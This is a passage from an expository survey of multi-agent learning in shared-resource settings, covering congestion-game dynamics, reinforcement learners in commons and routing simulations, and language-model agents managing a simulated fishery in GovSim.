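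The same thing can happen when players choose their strategies separately. If a large group relies on a short record, many players end up with similar strategies, and any pattern they find disappears once they all act on it. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* calls this the "maladaptive phase". In this phase, the players' strategies can't use the record to predict the next winning side. Where the phase begins depends on the ratio of possible records to players, so a larger population needs a longer memory to escape it.

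### Learning with small steps

Rosenthal's potential function guarantees that agents reach an equilibrium if they improve their choices one at a time. Real users of a server or road rarely take turns changing their choices, so theorists have looked for learning rules that work when everyone adjusts at once.

One approach measures each agent's regret, which is its actual loss minus the loss it would have had by using the single best option throughout, with the others' choices unchanged. In the example of three agents who keep switching servers together, each has a loss of 3 per round. An agent that had stayed on one server would have shared it with both others in half the rounds and had it to itself in the rest, for an average loss of 2. Its regret is therefore 1 per round.

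A no-regret algorithm brings average regret to zero over time, which rules out endless switching of this kind. Roughgarden showed that when agents in congestion games use such algorithms, the price-of-anarchy bounds also apply to average cost, even if the agents' behavior never stabilizes. For very many small users, Bielawski and colleagues report the stronger result that the group is close to an equilibrium in almost all rounds.

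The best-known algorithm of this type is the multiplicative weights update. Suppose an agent chooses server 1 with probability x. After each round it multiplies the probability of each server by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that server's cost, and then rescales the two so that they add up to 1:

x′ = x(1 − ε)^c₁ / [x(1 − ε)^c₁ + (1 − x)(1 − ε)^c₂].

The learning rate ε lies between 0 and 1, and a higher ε makes the agent move away from a high-cost server faster. The agent has to know the costs of both servers, including the one it didn't use. To guarantee vanishing regret in every environment, it also has to lower ε over time. Software that must keep adapting to new conditions may not be able to do this, because its steps would eventually become too small to follow any change.

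### When everyone reacts at once

With a fixed ε, the result depends on how many users there are. Suppose a large population shares two servers whose cost equals their load, ε is 0.1, and 60 percent of users start on server 1. The percentage on server 1 then develops as follows:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total demand 30** | 60 | 44 | 53 | 48 | 51 | 49 | 50 |
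| **Total demand 60** | 60 | 30 | 85 | 6 | 94 | 6 | 94 |

At a demand of 30, users overcorrect slightly each time, but the swings die out. At a demand of 60, the same imbalance creates a bigger difference in cost, so users react more strongly. They overshoot, which creates an even bigger cost difference in the opposite direction, and their split ends up swinging between 6 and 94 percent forever.

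Chotibut and colleagues worked out where the change occurs. Let b be the share of users on server 1 at equilibrium, and let

a = s · N · ln(1/(1 − ε)),

where N is total demand and s is the sum of the two servers' cost increases per unit of load. The equilibrium is unstable if a is above 2/(b(1 − b)). For two equal servers this limit is 8, which in the example corresponds to a demand of about 38. Halving ε roughly doubles the demand that the group can handle. But for any fixed ε, however small, there is a demand at which the users stop converging.

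The even split is the only equilibrium in this game and also the optimum, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1 and a bad equilibrium can't explain the instability. Yet the average user's cost in the bottom row of the table ends up at about 53.5 per round, compared with 30 under an even split. Michailidis and colleagues define the price of learning as the cost under the agents' current policies divided by the optimal cost. Here it is 1.78, and as demand grows it approaches 2, the worst possible value for two equal servers.

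Averages over time hide the crowding. Chotibut and colleagues proved that the average share of users on each server converges exactly to its equilibrium value, whether or not the users ever settle. An operator who looked only at daily averages would see each server handling half of total demand, even if nearly all users crowded onto one server or the other in every round.

If the servers differ, so that b is not one half, high enough demand produces Li–Yorke chaos. The system then has cycles of every length. It also has uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and then separate. In practice, forecasting the load many rounds ahead may become impossible even for someone who knows the update rule.

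These results are consistent with the no-regret guarantees, which require the step size ε to shrink. When it does, a fixed population eventually settles. But Chotibut and colleagues show that the chaotic, inefficient period before that can be arbitrarily long if the population is large, and that it never ends if demand keeps growing fast enough to offset the smaller steps.

Instability can arise with only two agents. In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) studied two agents choosing between two servers, each with a delay equal to half its load. They set ε to 1 − e⁻¹⁰, just below 1, and started both agents with the same probabilities. From almost every such start, both agents' probability of choosing server 1 ends up alternating together between about 14 and 86 percent. When one server's delay is 1.4 times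 the other's at the same load, and ε is even closer to 1, the same rule produces chaos.

The problem disappears if agents multiply each probability by (1 − ε · cost) instead of (1 − ε)^cost. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that the expected potential then falls in every round until the agents reach a fixed point, in any congestion game and even if every agent has its own ε. If the fixed points are isolated and agents start with a nonzero probability on every option, they reach a Nash equilibrium.

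The two rules differ partly in how sharply they cut an option's weight. If ε is nearly 1 and an option costs 0.5, the exponential rule cuts its weight by more than 99 percent, whereas the linear rule only halves it. The linear rule also requires 1 − ε · cost to stay positive. With 60 agents on a server whose cost equals its load, ε would have to be below 1/60. Agents must therefore take smaller steps as the possible crowd grows, and a designer could ensure this only by knowing how bad congestion might get.

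### Which differences between agents help

The switching agents all started alike and learned at the same speed. Bielawski and colleagues let agents differ in both respects. They proved that the agents still converge if all of them learn slowly, and that chaos still occurs if the two options have different costs and all agents learn fast enough. The population also behaved chaotically in one simulation with 999 types of agent, where the fastest learned seven times as quickly as the slowest and starting probabilities ranged from almost 0 to 92 percent.

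Differences in learning speed are of limited help because all learners respond to the same congestion. When server 1 is crowded, they all shift towards server 2, and the fast learners shift more.

Differences in preference can do more, as one can work out from the same model. Near an equilibrium, each round multiplies a small imbalance by

1 − (the average over all agents of a · x(1 − x)).

The equilibrium becomes unstable when that average exceeds 2. The factor x(1 − x) is largest, at 0.25, for an agent that picks each server half the time, and falls to 0.09 for one that picks the same server 90 percent of the time. In the example with a demand of 60, a is 12.6. If every agent picks each server half the time, the average is 3.2 and the swings grow. If half the agents pick server 1 with a probability of 90 percent and the other half pick server 2 with that probability, the loads are just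 as even, but the average is only 1.1 and a small imbalance disappears within a few rounds. Agents that strongly favor one server react less to small changes in cost, so they don't overshoot together.

*Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) studies games in which each agent uses one resource and the same crowding can affect agents differently. One AI assistant might need fast answers while another can wait. Rosenthal's potential no longer works in general, because a single number cannot track payoffs that differ from agent to agent. Milchtaich nevertheless proved that a pure equilibrium always exists. If there are only two resources, agents that switch one at a time to improve their own payoffs also still reach one.

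With three resources they may not, even if every agent makes its best available move. Suppose three agents share servers A, B and C, and each can use only two of them. Its favourite server costs it 1 if it is alone there and 4 if it has company. Its other server costs it 2 alone and 3 with company. Agent 1 prefers C to B, agent 2 prefers A to C, and agent 3 prefers B to A. These costs satisfy Milchtaich's conditions for the following cycle, which starts with agent 1 on B and the other two on A:

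| Move | Change in the agent's cost | Agents 1, 2 and 3 are now on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 goes from B to C | 2 to 1 | C, A, A |
| Agent 2 goes from A to C | 4 to 3 | C, C, A |
| Agent 3 goes from A to B | 2 to 1 | C, C, B |
| Agent 1 goes from C to B | 4 to 3 | B, C, B |
| Agent 2 goes from C to A | 2 to 1 | B, A, B |
| Agent 3 goes from B to A | 4 to 3 | B, A, A |

Each move lowers the moving agent's cost by 1, yet after six moves the agents are back where they began. They keep missing a good equilibrium in which each has its favourite server to itself at a cost of 1. After the first move, for example, agent 3 could have reached it by moving to B, but agent 2 moved instead.

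The cycle depends on the agents moving in that exact order. Milchtaich proved that from any starting point, some sequence of best responses leads to an equilibrium. With three agents and three servers, a sequence of at most 18 moves is enough. So if agents move one at a time and the next to move is chosen at random, the group will almost surely reach an equilibrium eventually. Random timing helps here in the same way as the random delays that programs use before retrying a busy service.

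Agents may differ in the load they put on a resource as well as in their preferences. For example, one assistant may submit a short question and another a whole codebase. Milchtaich showed that a game with both kinds of difference and more than two resources may have no pure equilibrium. When there is none, at least one agent can always gain by switching resources, so agents that switch whenever they can gain will never stop switching, even if they move one at a time and in random order.

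## Simulations: reinforcement learners in commons and on congested routes

Milchtaich's agents know the payoff they would get from each server at the current load. Reinforcement learners have to estimate it by trying the servers, and their estimates go out of date because the other agents are learning too.

### Learning while the others learn

Q-learning takes its name from the reward estimates Q(o, a) introduced earlier. After each action, the agent corrects its estimate:

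Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(o′, b) − Q(o, a)].

The square brackets contain the error in the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the error that the agent corrects at once. (In the fish war, α stood for the growth of the stock.)

Suppose an agent has learned that a visit to one corner of a map yields 5 apples. Other agents then discover the corner, and a visit yields only 2. If the learning rate α is 0.1 and the agent ignores rewards after the visit, its estimate drops to 4.7 after one more visit and is still about 3 after ten. By then the others may have left. If the agent stores a separate estimate for each action and stops going to the corner, its estimate for going there stays at the last value, whatever happens in the corner.

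A lone agent in an unchanging world can get rid of such errors by trying everything often enough. When several agents learn at once, the true values keep changing, partly because the others react to what the agent does. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues nevertheless used independent learners in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). They describe this as a form of bounded rationality, because no agent reasons about how the others learn. Their agents learn from a store of recent experience and discard older steps so that their estimates can follow the others' changing behaviour. Exploration also changes each agent's surroundings. All the agents start by acting at random, and the share of random moves then falls to 10 percent, so the surroundings would change during training even for an agent that learned nothing.

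### The commons game

Perolat and colleagues applied this method to a renewable stock of apples on a grid. The chance that a picked apple grows back in a given step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

A picked apple grows back after 10 steps on average when five apples are around it, but after 100 when there is only one. Once a patch is bare, it stays bare until the map resets, so each patch can collapse separately.

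Agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the target can't collect apples while it is away, and the shooter spends time aiming that it could have spent collecting them.

Perolat and colleagues first trained one agent alone, on a small map where a player moving at random sometimes picks every apple. The agent learned to harvest efficiently without using up the apples, so the algorithm can learn about regrowth.

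For groups, they track equality and three other measures:

- Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples.
- Peace is the average number of agents that are not in time-out.

Sustainability is about 500 if agents harvest steadily through a 1,000-step episode, and about 250 if they harvest steadily but strip the map by step 500. Like survival time, this measure means little without the total payoff.

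For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents wander and pick the apples they come across. So many apples remain that efficiency is near its peak. The agents gradually get better at finding dense patches, and they stop using the beam because it doesn't benefit them.

Then each agent learns to pick apples as fast as it can, and the patches have no time to recover. At the worst point in training, the map is bare about halfway through the episode, and the agents collect less than half as many apples as they did when they acted at random.

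From about episode 1,500, the agents learn to remove a rival when apples are scarce and take the apples it would have taken. They then start doing this when apples are more plentiful, too. Peace declines, but efficiency and sustainability recover and end slightly above their original levels.

The stock recovers because the beam reduces the number of agents harvesting at any one time. In the fish war, too, fewer users leave more of the stock. When Perolat and colleagues repeated the training with the beam disabled, sustainability ended up considerably lower, and agents frequently emptied the map before the episode ended. This result is the best evidence that the agents had not learned restraint.

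*Gossip Agents* (2026) also attributes the recovery to exclusion rather than voluntary restraint. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026), which uses the game to test a way of regulating agents, instead says that agents in the last phase balance immediate reward against preserving the commons. This description makes the result sound more encouraging than the control experiment justifies.

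### Territory and inequality

In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent learned to guard a territory and kept the apple stock inside it healthy, while the other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map. The armed agent moved around less than the others and collected more apples. These results fit the theory of the sole owner.

When all twelve agents had the beam, the layout of the map determined how unequal they became. Perolat and colleagues put apples in walled regions. Where each region had a single entrance, the first agent that learned to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. If the regions were equally productive, the others eventually caught up, but if one was richer, they never did. With extra entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn gained no such advantage.

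The agents still faced a social dilemma after 3,000 episodes. Perolat and colleagues compared agents that used the beam with agents that did not, and found that those using it had higher payoffs in every mix of the two. At equilibrium, therefore, all agents use the beam. But the group would have collected the most if seven agents had not used it.

### Scarcity and aggression

Perolat and colleagues built on the slightly earlier work of Leibo and colleagues, who had asked how to recognize a social dilemma in games of this kind. In the two assistants' game, pressing is a single move. On a grid, cooperation is a pattern that extends over hundreds of moves, so Leibo and colleagues apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. They train some policies under conditions that produce peaceful behaviour and others under conditions that produce aggression. They then play the policies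 against each other and record four average payoffs:

- R, when both cooperate
- P, when both defect
- S, for a cooperator facing a defector
- T, for a defector facing a cooperator

The game is a sequential social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if at least one of two temptations, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S), is present. The first version of the assistants' game, with R = 6, P = 3, S = 2 and T = 8, meets these conditions and has both temptations.

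In Gathering, a game by Leibo and colleagues, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes a rival after two hits. Apples return after a fixed time however many the agents pick, so the agents cannot deplete them. This makes the resource closer to a fixed capacity than to a renewable stock. Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps while varying how quickly apples returned and how long a removed agent stayed away. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce. They also became more aggressive when removals lasted longer, since a successful attack then gave the attacker more time alone with the apples. In its summary of the work, DeepMind (2017) adds that agents capable of more complex strategies attacked more often.

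Aggression therefore has different effects in the two games. In Gathering it wastes time and lowers the total, as noted in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which reuses the game for policies written by language models. In the commons game it also has a benefit, because the apples a removed agent would have picked help other apples regrow. To predict whether conflict between agents would protect a resource or merely waste it, a designer first has to know whether its supply depends on past use.

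### Rewards that include other agents

The beam protects the apples by keeping some agents away from them. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tried changing what agents want. They adapted a formula from behavioural economics in which agent i, one of N, receives

rᵢ − e/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − g/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

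The first sum is over agents that are ahead of agent i, and its weight, e, could loosely be called envy. The second is over agents that are behind, and its weight, g, is something like guilt. Two agents rarely pick an apple at the same moment, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards fade. Their strongest results came with e = 5 and g = 0.05.

Suppose one of five agents has a running total of 6 and the others have 2 each. An envious agent with a total of 2 loses 5/4 · 4 = 5 points in every step, while an apple is worth only 1 point. If the leader feels guilt, it loses 0.05/4 · 16 = 0.2 points.

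Hughes and colleagues tested this in Harvest, a version of the commons game with five agents, in which the beam fines agents instead of removing them. Agents that cared only about their own apples failed to sustain the stock. Guilt helped slightly when all five agents had it. Envy helped much more, and worked even when only one of the five was envious. Hughes and colleagues explain that envious agents fine those who pull ahead. An agent that overharvests is then worse off immediately, so it doesn't have to work out that overharvesting will empty the map hundreds of steps later.

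This resembles Ostrom's communities more than the time-out beam does, because the fines discourage overuse without reducing the number of users. But envy did not improve cooperation in the game Cleanup, where agents have to leave the apples and clean a polluted water supply so that more apples can grow, although guilt did.

A later result is less favourable to this approach. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), selfish and inequity-averse learners in Harvest both improved quickly, peaked and then declined to a much lower level. Agents whose rewards combined altruism with fairness learned more slowly but kept improving until the end of training. They finished at about the level where the other two groups had peaked, so their advantage came from avoiding the decline rather than from finding a much better way of harvesting.

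### Sharing information

Agents may overuse a resource because they cannot tell what the others are about to do. Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) examined this in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, using four controllers that each draw water through a valve from the same treatment plant. An open valve takes 0.025 units per step. The plant starts with 0.5 units and refills at a constant rate. The episode ends if the plant runs dry. At a refill rate of 0.1, all four valves can stay open forever. At 0.03, the controllers have to keep them closed about 70 percent of the time.

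Pretorius and colleagues compared seven learning algorithms. In one, controllers share nothing. In three, they share information such as observations or policies with their neighbours, and in the other three they also learn to send messages. In the main experiments, a controller's reward included a tenth of what its neighbours delivered.

Controllers generally closed their valves more often when water was scarcer. But at the lowest refill rate, when restraint was most needed, the controllers that shared nothing and two of the groups that shared information without messages showed much less restraint than at the next-lowest rate.

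Pretorius and colleagues then mixed restrained and greedy policies from each algorithm at a refill rate of 0.055. NeurComm, one of the three messaging algorithms, was the only algorithm under which a controller never did better by being greedy. Pretorius and colleagues describe its equilibrium as stable and optimal for both the individual controllers and the group.

That result depends on the reward. When controllers were rewarded only for their own sector, only the other two messaging algorithms, DIAL and CommNet, had an equilibrium in which full cooperation was best for both the individual and the group. Some of the payoff estimates also had an effective sample size of one. The experiments give good reason to think that shared information can change whether agents benefit from restraint, but not that any of the algorithms solves the commons problem.

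### The commons tasks today

Agents that train together may adapt to each other's habits and fail with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a test suite that checks for this by placing trained agents in familiar games with new partners. The first version had about 85 such scenarios. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) counts more than 250 in the second version, which covers over 50 games, including Commons Harvest. Some variants of Commons Harvest have rooms filled with apples, according to *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). The rooms matter because walls made it easier for agents to exclude each other in Perolat and colleagues' simulations.

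*Beyond the high score* (2025) explains how a contest based on Melting Pot scored its entries. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, rescaled so that 0 matches the worst reference agents and 1 the best. It leaves out their partners' rewards, so agents could score well in Commons Harvest by taking apples from their partners. A score above 1 also does not show that the apple stock survived.

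Newer work has made the tasks faster to run, but researchers still use different versions of them. *SocialJax* (2025) provides nine games that run on graphics processors and criticizes earlier suites for being slow and lacking a standard evaluation. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) reduces Commons Harvest to two agents and 16 apples on an 8-by-8 grid that both agents can see in full. This removes two difficulties of the original task, the larger number of agents and their limited view.

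Studies also use different measures. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) reports that its method collected more apples in Harvest than two established methods, MAPPO and QMIX. It ranks the three by a "Sustainability Index", which is total reward multiplied by equality. The index leaves out the stock of apples and when agents collected them, so a group that quickly emptied the map but shared the harvest evenly could still score fairly well. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) instead measures how many steps pass before an agent eats the last apple. It tests current frontier language models in open-ended versions of Harvest and Cleanup, and finds that they show promise but none fully resolves either dilemma.

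None of these studies shows a group of self-interested independent learners sustaining the stock without help. In the groups that do better, agents can remove or fine each other, they share information, or a designer has changed their rewards or training method. This matches the theory for users who respond only to the current stock. But because the studies differ in the number of agents, the map, the type of beam and the measure of success, they don't show which kind of help works best.

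### Q-learners on Braess's network

On Braess's network, the Nash equilibrium is itself inefficient, so learners that fail to reach it may be better off. Carissimo and colleagues simulated 100 Q-learners that choose between "up", "down" and "cross" 100,000 times. Each keeps one estimate per route and updates only the route it took:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α · (r − Q(a)).

The formula has no discount factor, because the network is the same in every round and an agent's choice affects its future only through what the others learn. In the main experiments, each agent picks a route at random 1 percent of the time throughout.

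Suppose a share c of the agents use "cross" and the rest split evenly between "up" and "down". A trip then takes 1 + c on "cross" and 1.5 + c/2 on each of the other routes, so "cross" is faster until every agent uses it, when all three routes take 2. The average travel time is 1.5 + c²/2. It rises only from 1.5 to 1.625 when half the agents use "cross", so the group loses little until most of its members have switched.

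Depending on their settings, the learners either stay at the equilibrium or go through cycles. In a cycle, average travel time drops suddenly from near 2 towards the optimum of 1.5 and then climbs back gradually. The routes' travel times probably explain this pattern. When nearly everyone is on "cross", the three routes take almost the same time, so small fluctuations can make many agents prefer another route at once. As they leave, the routes they move to also become faster, so they stay there and keep their old estimate of about 2 for "cross". At 1 percent exploration, an agent tries "cross" by chance only about once in 300 rounds. With α at 0.7, an agent that tries it when it is nearly empty lowers its estimate from 2 to 1.3 and switches. Other agents switch in the same way, one after another, until "cross" is crowded again.

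Carissimo and colleagues attribute the cycles to this kind of delay, in which estimates of unused routes lag behind actual conditions. Three settings determine how much the group gains:

- **Learning rate.** Average travel time was lowest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, which produced short cycles. With α at 0.01, the cycles were long and the group's average was worse.
- **Feedback about other routes.** In some runs, agents also updated their estimates of the routes they had not taken. If they did so as fast as for their own route, the cycles disappeared and the group stayed near the equilibrium.
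- **Exploration.** Low, constant exploration gave good results. Carissimo and colleagues chose 1 percent because earlier work had found the most coordination at that level.

The results were similar whether agents started with random estimates or with estimates that led them all to choose "cross", so random starting estimates alone do not explain the cycles.

On Braess's network, the equilibrium is the worst of the states in the example, so a group that keeps leaving it does better on average. Swings had the opposite effect in the two-server game of Chotibut and colleagues, where the equilibrium was also the optimum and any departure from it wasted time.

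The gain is fragile because it depends on nearly everyone using settings that are not in their own interest. If all the other agents have an α of 0.6, a single agent does best with an α of about 0.01, which averages out the fluctuations that the others cause. If all the others learn very slowly, it does best by learning fast. Carissimo and colleagues found no single learning rate that everyone would want to keep if everyone else used it. They conclude that designers who each choose settings for their own agent would get a mixture of rates and little or no improvement on the equilibrium. An agent also always benefits from using information about the other routes, although the whole group is slower if everyone does. A navigation company that controlled all the agents could choose the better settings for them, but competing companies would have no reason to.

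The cycles also depend on the learning rule. In *D3C* (2020), agents that learn by gradient descent, adjusting their route probabilities in small steps to reduce travel time, settled at the equilibrium of a Braess network, where total travel time was 80/65, or about 1.23, times the optimum. Agents using the paper's method, which lets them compromise, brought the average ratio close to 1. Learners can therefore stay at an inefficient equilibrium, and the escape that Carissimo and colleagues found may be specific to Q-learning with continued exploration.

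### Who gains when learners differ

An average can hide that some agents do much worse than others. Michailidis and colleagues studied this by giving Q-learners from their two starting points different learning rates. They kept the average rate at 0.2 and varied the ratio between the two groups from 5:1 to 1:5, so at the extremes one group had a rate of 0.33 and the other 0.07. The different rates represent unequal resources, since commuters with more money and flexible time may find it easier to try new routes.

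On the Braess network with two starting points, groups that learned equally fast ended up between the equilibrium and the optimum, and neither group had a lasting advantage. When one group learned faster, it had shorter travel times throughout training and at the end. Total travel time was about the same in both cases, so an operator who monitored only the total would have missed the inequality.

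In the simplified Amsterdam metro, equilibrium theory predicts that each extension shortens travel times and narrows the gap between passengers from the west and east. The difference in their average travel time falls from 27 to 13.75 with the line that opened in 2018, and to 4.52 with a hypothetical further link. The learners only partly matched this prediction. Without the further link, they eventually reached an efficient outcome, though this took thousands of rounds when their learning rates were very unequal. On the network with the 2018 line, if passengers from the east learned faster, those from the west ended up with longer travel times than at equilibrium. With the further link, some combinations of learning rates left the system permanently less efficient than the optimum.

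These findings seem to conflict with those of Carissimo and colleagues, who found that a slow learner can do best among fast ones. Whether learning fast helps an agent probably depends on how long the others keep exploring. In the simulations of Carissimo and colleagues, exploration never stops, so the environment stays noisy and an agent benefits from averaging over many rounds. In those of Michailidis and colleagues, exploration fades out. Fast learners can take advantage of a new link before the others adapt, and slow learners may stop experimenting before their estimates catch up. Patience plays no real part in either study. The formula of Michailidis and colleagues includes a discount factor, but the discounted term added to the target is the same whichever route the agent took.

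### Vehicles in simulated cities

Real road networks have far more routes than these models. *RouteRL* (2025) connects learning agents to SUMO, a program that simulates the movement of individual vehicles. Simulated human drivers first learn their routes over 100 days. Some then become autonomous vehicles, which continue learning with a reinforcement-learning algorithm. On a network based on Cologne, introducing autonomous vehicles could lengthen the human drivers' travel times. In a Manhattan experiment, the autonomous vehicles arrived earlier than the human drivers under every type of behaviour tested, including selfish behaviour. Owners would thus have a reason to adopt such vehicles even if overall traffic did not improve.

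*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025) uses the same framework. Its vehicles can see which routes the vehicles that left earlier chose, but the paper concludes that they also have to take others into account to find the best outcome. This matches the theory of tolls, in which drivers choose efficiently once they pay for the delay they cause.

Reward design may not be enough at the scale of a city. *URB* (2025) tested four multi-agent learning algorithms and three simpler baselines on tasks drawn from 29 real traffic networks, and found that current approaches scale poorly. Results from three-route networks therefore indicate how learning vehicles might affect traffic, but are a poor basis for predicting travel times in a particular city.

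### How settings shape the results

Training agents for longer can reverse a conclusion. Perolat and colleagues would have reported a healthy commons if they had stopped after 800 episodes, and a ruined one if they had stopped after 1,500. The recovery through conflict appeared only with longer training. The theory gives no way to tell which of these stages corresponds to a deployed agent, which may have trained extensively before release but never alongside the agents it will meet.

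Researchers also choose the agents' rewards. Hughes and colleagues searched over strengths of envy and guilt and reported the strongest results, so their simulations show that such preferences can help, but not that agents would develop them. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) shows that a small addition to the rewards can matter a lot. In a cooking game, most earlier researchers had given agents extra rewards during training. The suite's baseline agents trained without them and scored very low.

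A simulation's map can favour a particular result. Perolat and colleagues designed their large map so that several agents together could easily pick all the apples, but one agent alone could not. This is a reasonable way to study a tragedy of the commons, but the simulation therefore cannot show how often such tragedies would occur.

Perolat and colleagues' agents also started each episode with a full stock, and they emptied the map in episode after episode before they learned to guard it. A real stock does not reset after it falls below its collapse level, so agents that learned only by trial and error on a real fishery or aquifer could destroy it long before they discovered how to share it.

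## Experiments: language-model agents that can talk, vote or command

Reinforcement learners learn about overfishing by depleting the stock. Language-model agents start with whatever their training text contains about fisheries and fairness, and they can discuss a limit before the stock runs out. Talking greatly helped people manage shared resources in Ostrom's laboratory experiments, so researchers have tested whether it also helps groups of language models.

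### GovSim

The lake that Piatti and colleagues simulated, where the remaining fish double each month, is part of GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation. Five agents, all running on the same model, fish the lake for twelve months. At the start of each month, every agent privately decides how much to take. GovSim carries out the five decisions at once and reveals who took what, and then the agents talk freely.

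The agents can safely catch up to half the current stock in total, or 10 tons each when the lake is full. If each takes 12 tons in the first month, the second month starts with 80 tons. The lake can still recover if each then takes 6 tons, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. But if each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty before the agents first talk.

GovSim uses this arithmetic in the fishery and two other scenarios. In one, each sheep eats one of a pasture's 100 hectares of grass a month. In the other, each pallet of widgets a factory makes pollutes 1 percent of a river's water.

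Piatti and colleagues ran each story five times per model, with these results:

| Model | Runs that lasted twelve months | Share of possible harvest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 55% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 49% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 52% |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 26% |
| Eight other models | 0 of 15 | 17–20% |

Even the best of these models is now more than two years old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the way the groups failed is more informative. Four of the eight models in the last row harvested exactly 100 units in every run, which means they used up the whole resource in the first month, before conversation could have helped.

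Piatti and colleagues also removed the conversations for the four models that survived in more than 10 percent of runs. Overuse rose by 21 or 22 percent (the paper gives both figures). The printed formula for this measure counts only harvests in which one agent takes more than the whole group safely could, so it would not count five agents taking 12 tons each. When agents could talk, more than half of what they wrote was negotiation, and they hardly ever threatened punishment.

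Agreements were easy to disrupt. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents manage the resource for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. With the newcomer, 33 percent of runs lasted twelve months, compared with 53 percent in the ordinary game, and the average harvest per agent was 35 units instead of 66. In one run, the newcomer took a large amount at first but cut back after the others objected.

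### One added sentence

In moral philosophy, universalization means judging an action by what would happen if everybody did it. Piatti and colleagues applied this idea by warning each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, groups given the warning survived four months longer, and their harvest, as a share of the maximum possible, rose by 24 percentage points.

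The sentence also stated the safe amount, so the agents no longer had to work it out. The improvement could therefore come from moral reasoning or from being told that amount.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery story with three runs per setup. GPT-4o groups lasted all twelve months without the sentence but caught only 59 percent of what they could have, compared with 97 percent when it was included. This suggests that the number in the sentence matters, because a number can correct agents who fish too little as well as those who fish too much, while an appeal to consider others should not make cautious agents fish more.

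GPT-4o-mini is an even clearer case. Its scores imply that without the sentence, each of the five agents took exactly 20 tons in the first month, an equal share of the lake, and that with it, each took exactly 10 tons every month, an equal share of what the lake can replace.

Otherwise the replication largely confirmed the original results. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o survived every fishery run, as did DeepSeek-V3, which the original study had not covered. The other nine models lasted two months or less on average. The original study reported lower survival rates for GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o because its averages included the pasture and the river, which were harder. The added sentence let GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Llama-3 models last the full year, but runs with both Llama-2 models still collapsed in the first month.

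### Newer models

A version of GovSim by Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gives scores for eight more recent models. It adds a rule that each agent needs 7 units a month. An agent that cannot cover this from its catch and savings has to leave the game permanently, which Rehm counts as starvation. The lake can replace 50 units a month and five agents need only 35, so there is room to spare. When the agents could talk but not make laws, the results were as follows:

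| Model | Runs that lasted twelve months | Runs in which nobody starved | Share of possible catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 61% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 88% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 92% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 56% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 59% |
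| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 22% |

Most of these models do much better than most of the 2024 models, but the added rule changes the task and gives agents a number to aim for. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents each took exactly 7 units every month, which kept them all in the game but left 30 percent of the possible catch unused.

Mistral Large 3 failed in the opposite way to the early models. Its groups never took more than the safe total in any month, yet on average fewer than two of the five agents were still in the game at the end. The others starved while the lake stayed healthy, so these runs would have looked successful if judged by the stock alone. Five of the eight models are their makers' smaller ones, so these scores don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

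### Agents that write laws

Rehm mainly studied what happens when such groups govern themselves. In GovSim-SelfGovern, an agent can propose a law each month as a short Python program. Laws can cap catches, fine offenders, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or remove a member. Before the vote, the simulation runs each proposal on a copy of the game and shows the voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law applies every month until the agents repeal it. According to Rehm, an earlier study by Faulkner and colleagues added elected leaders to the fishery, but the leaders could only steer the discussion, and each agent still chose its own catch.

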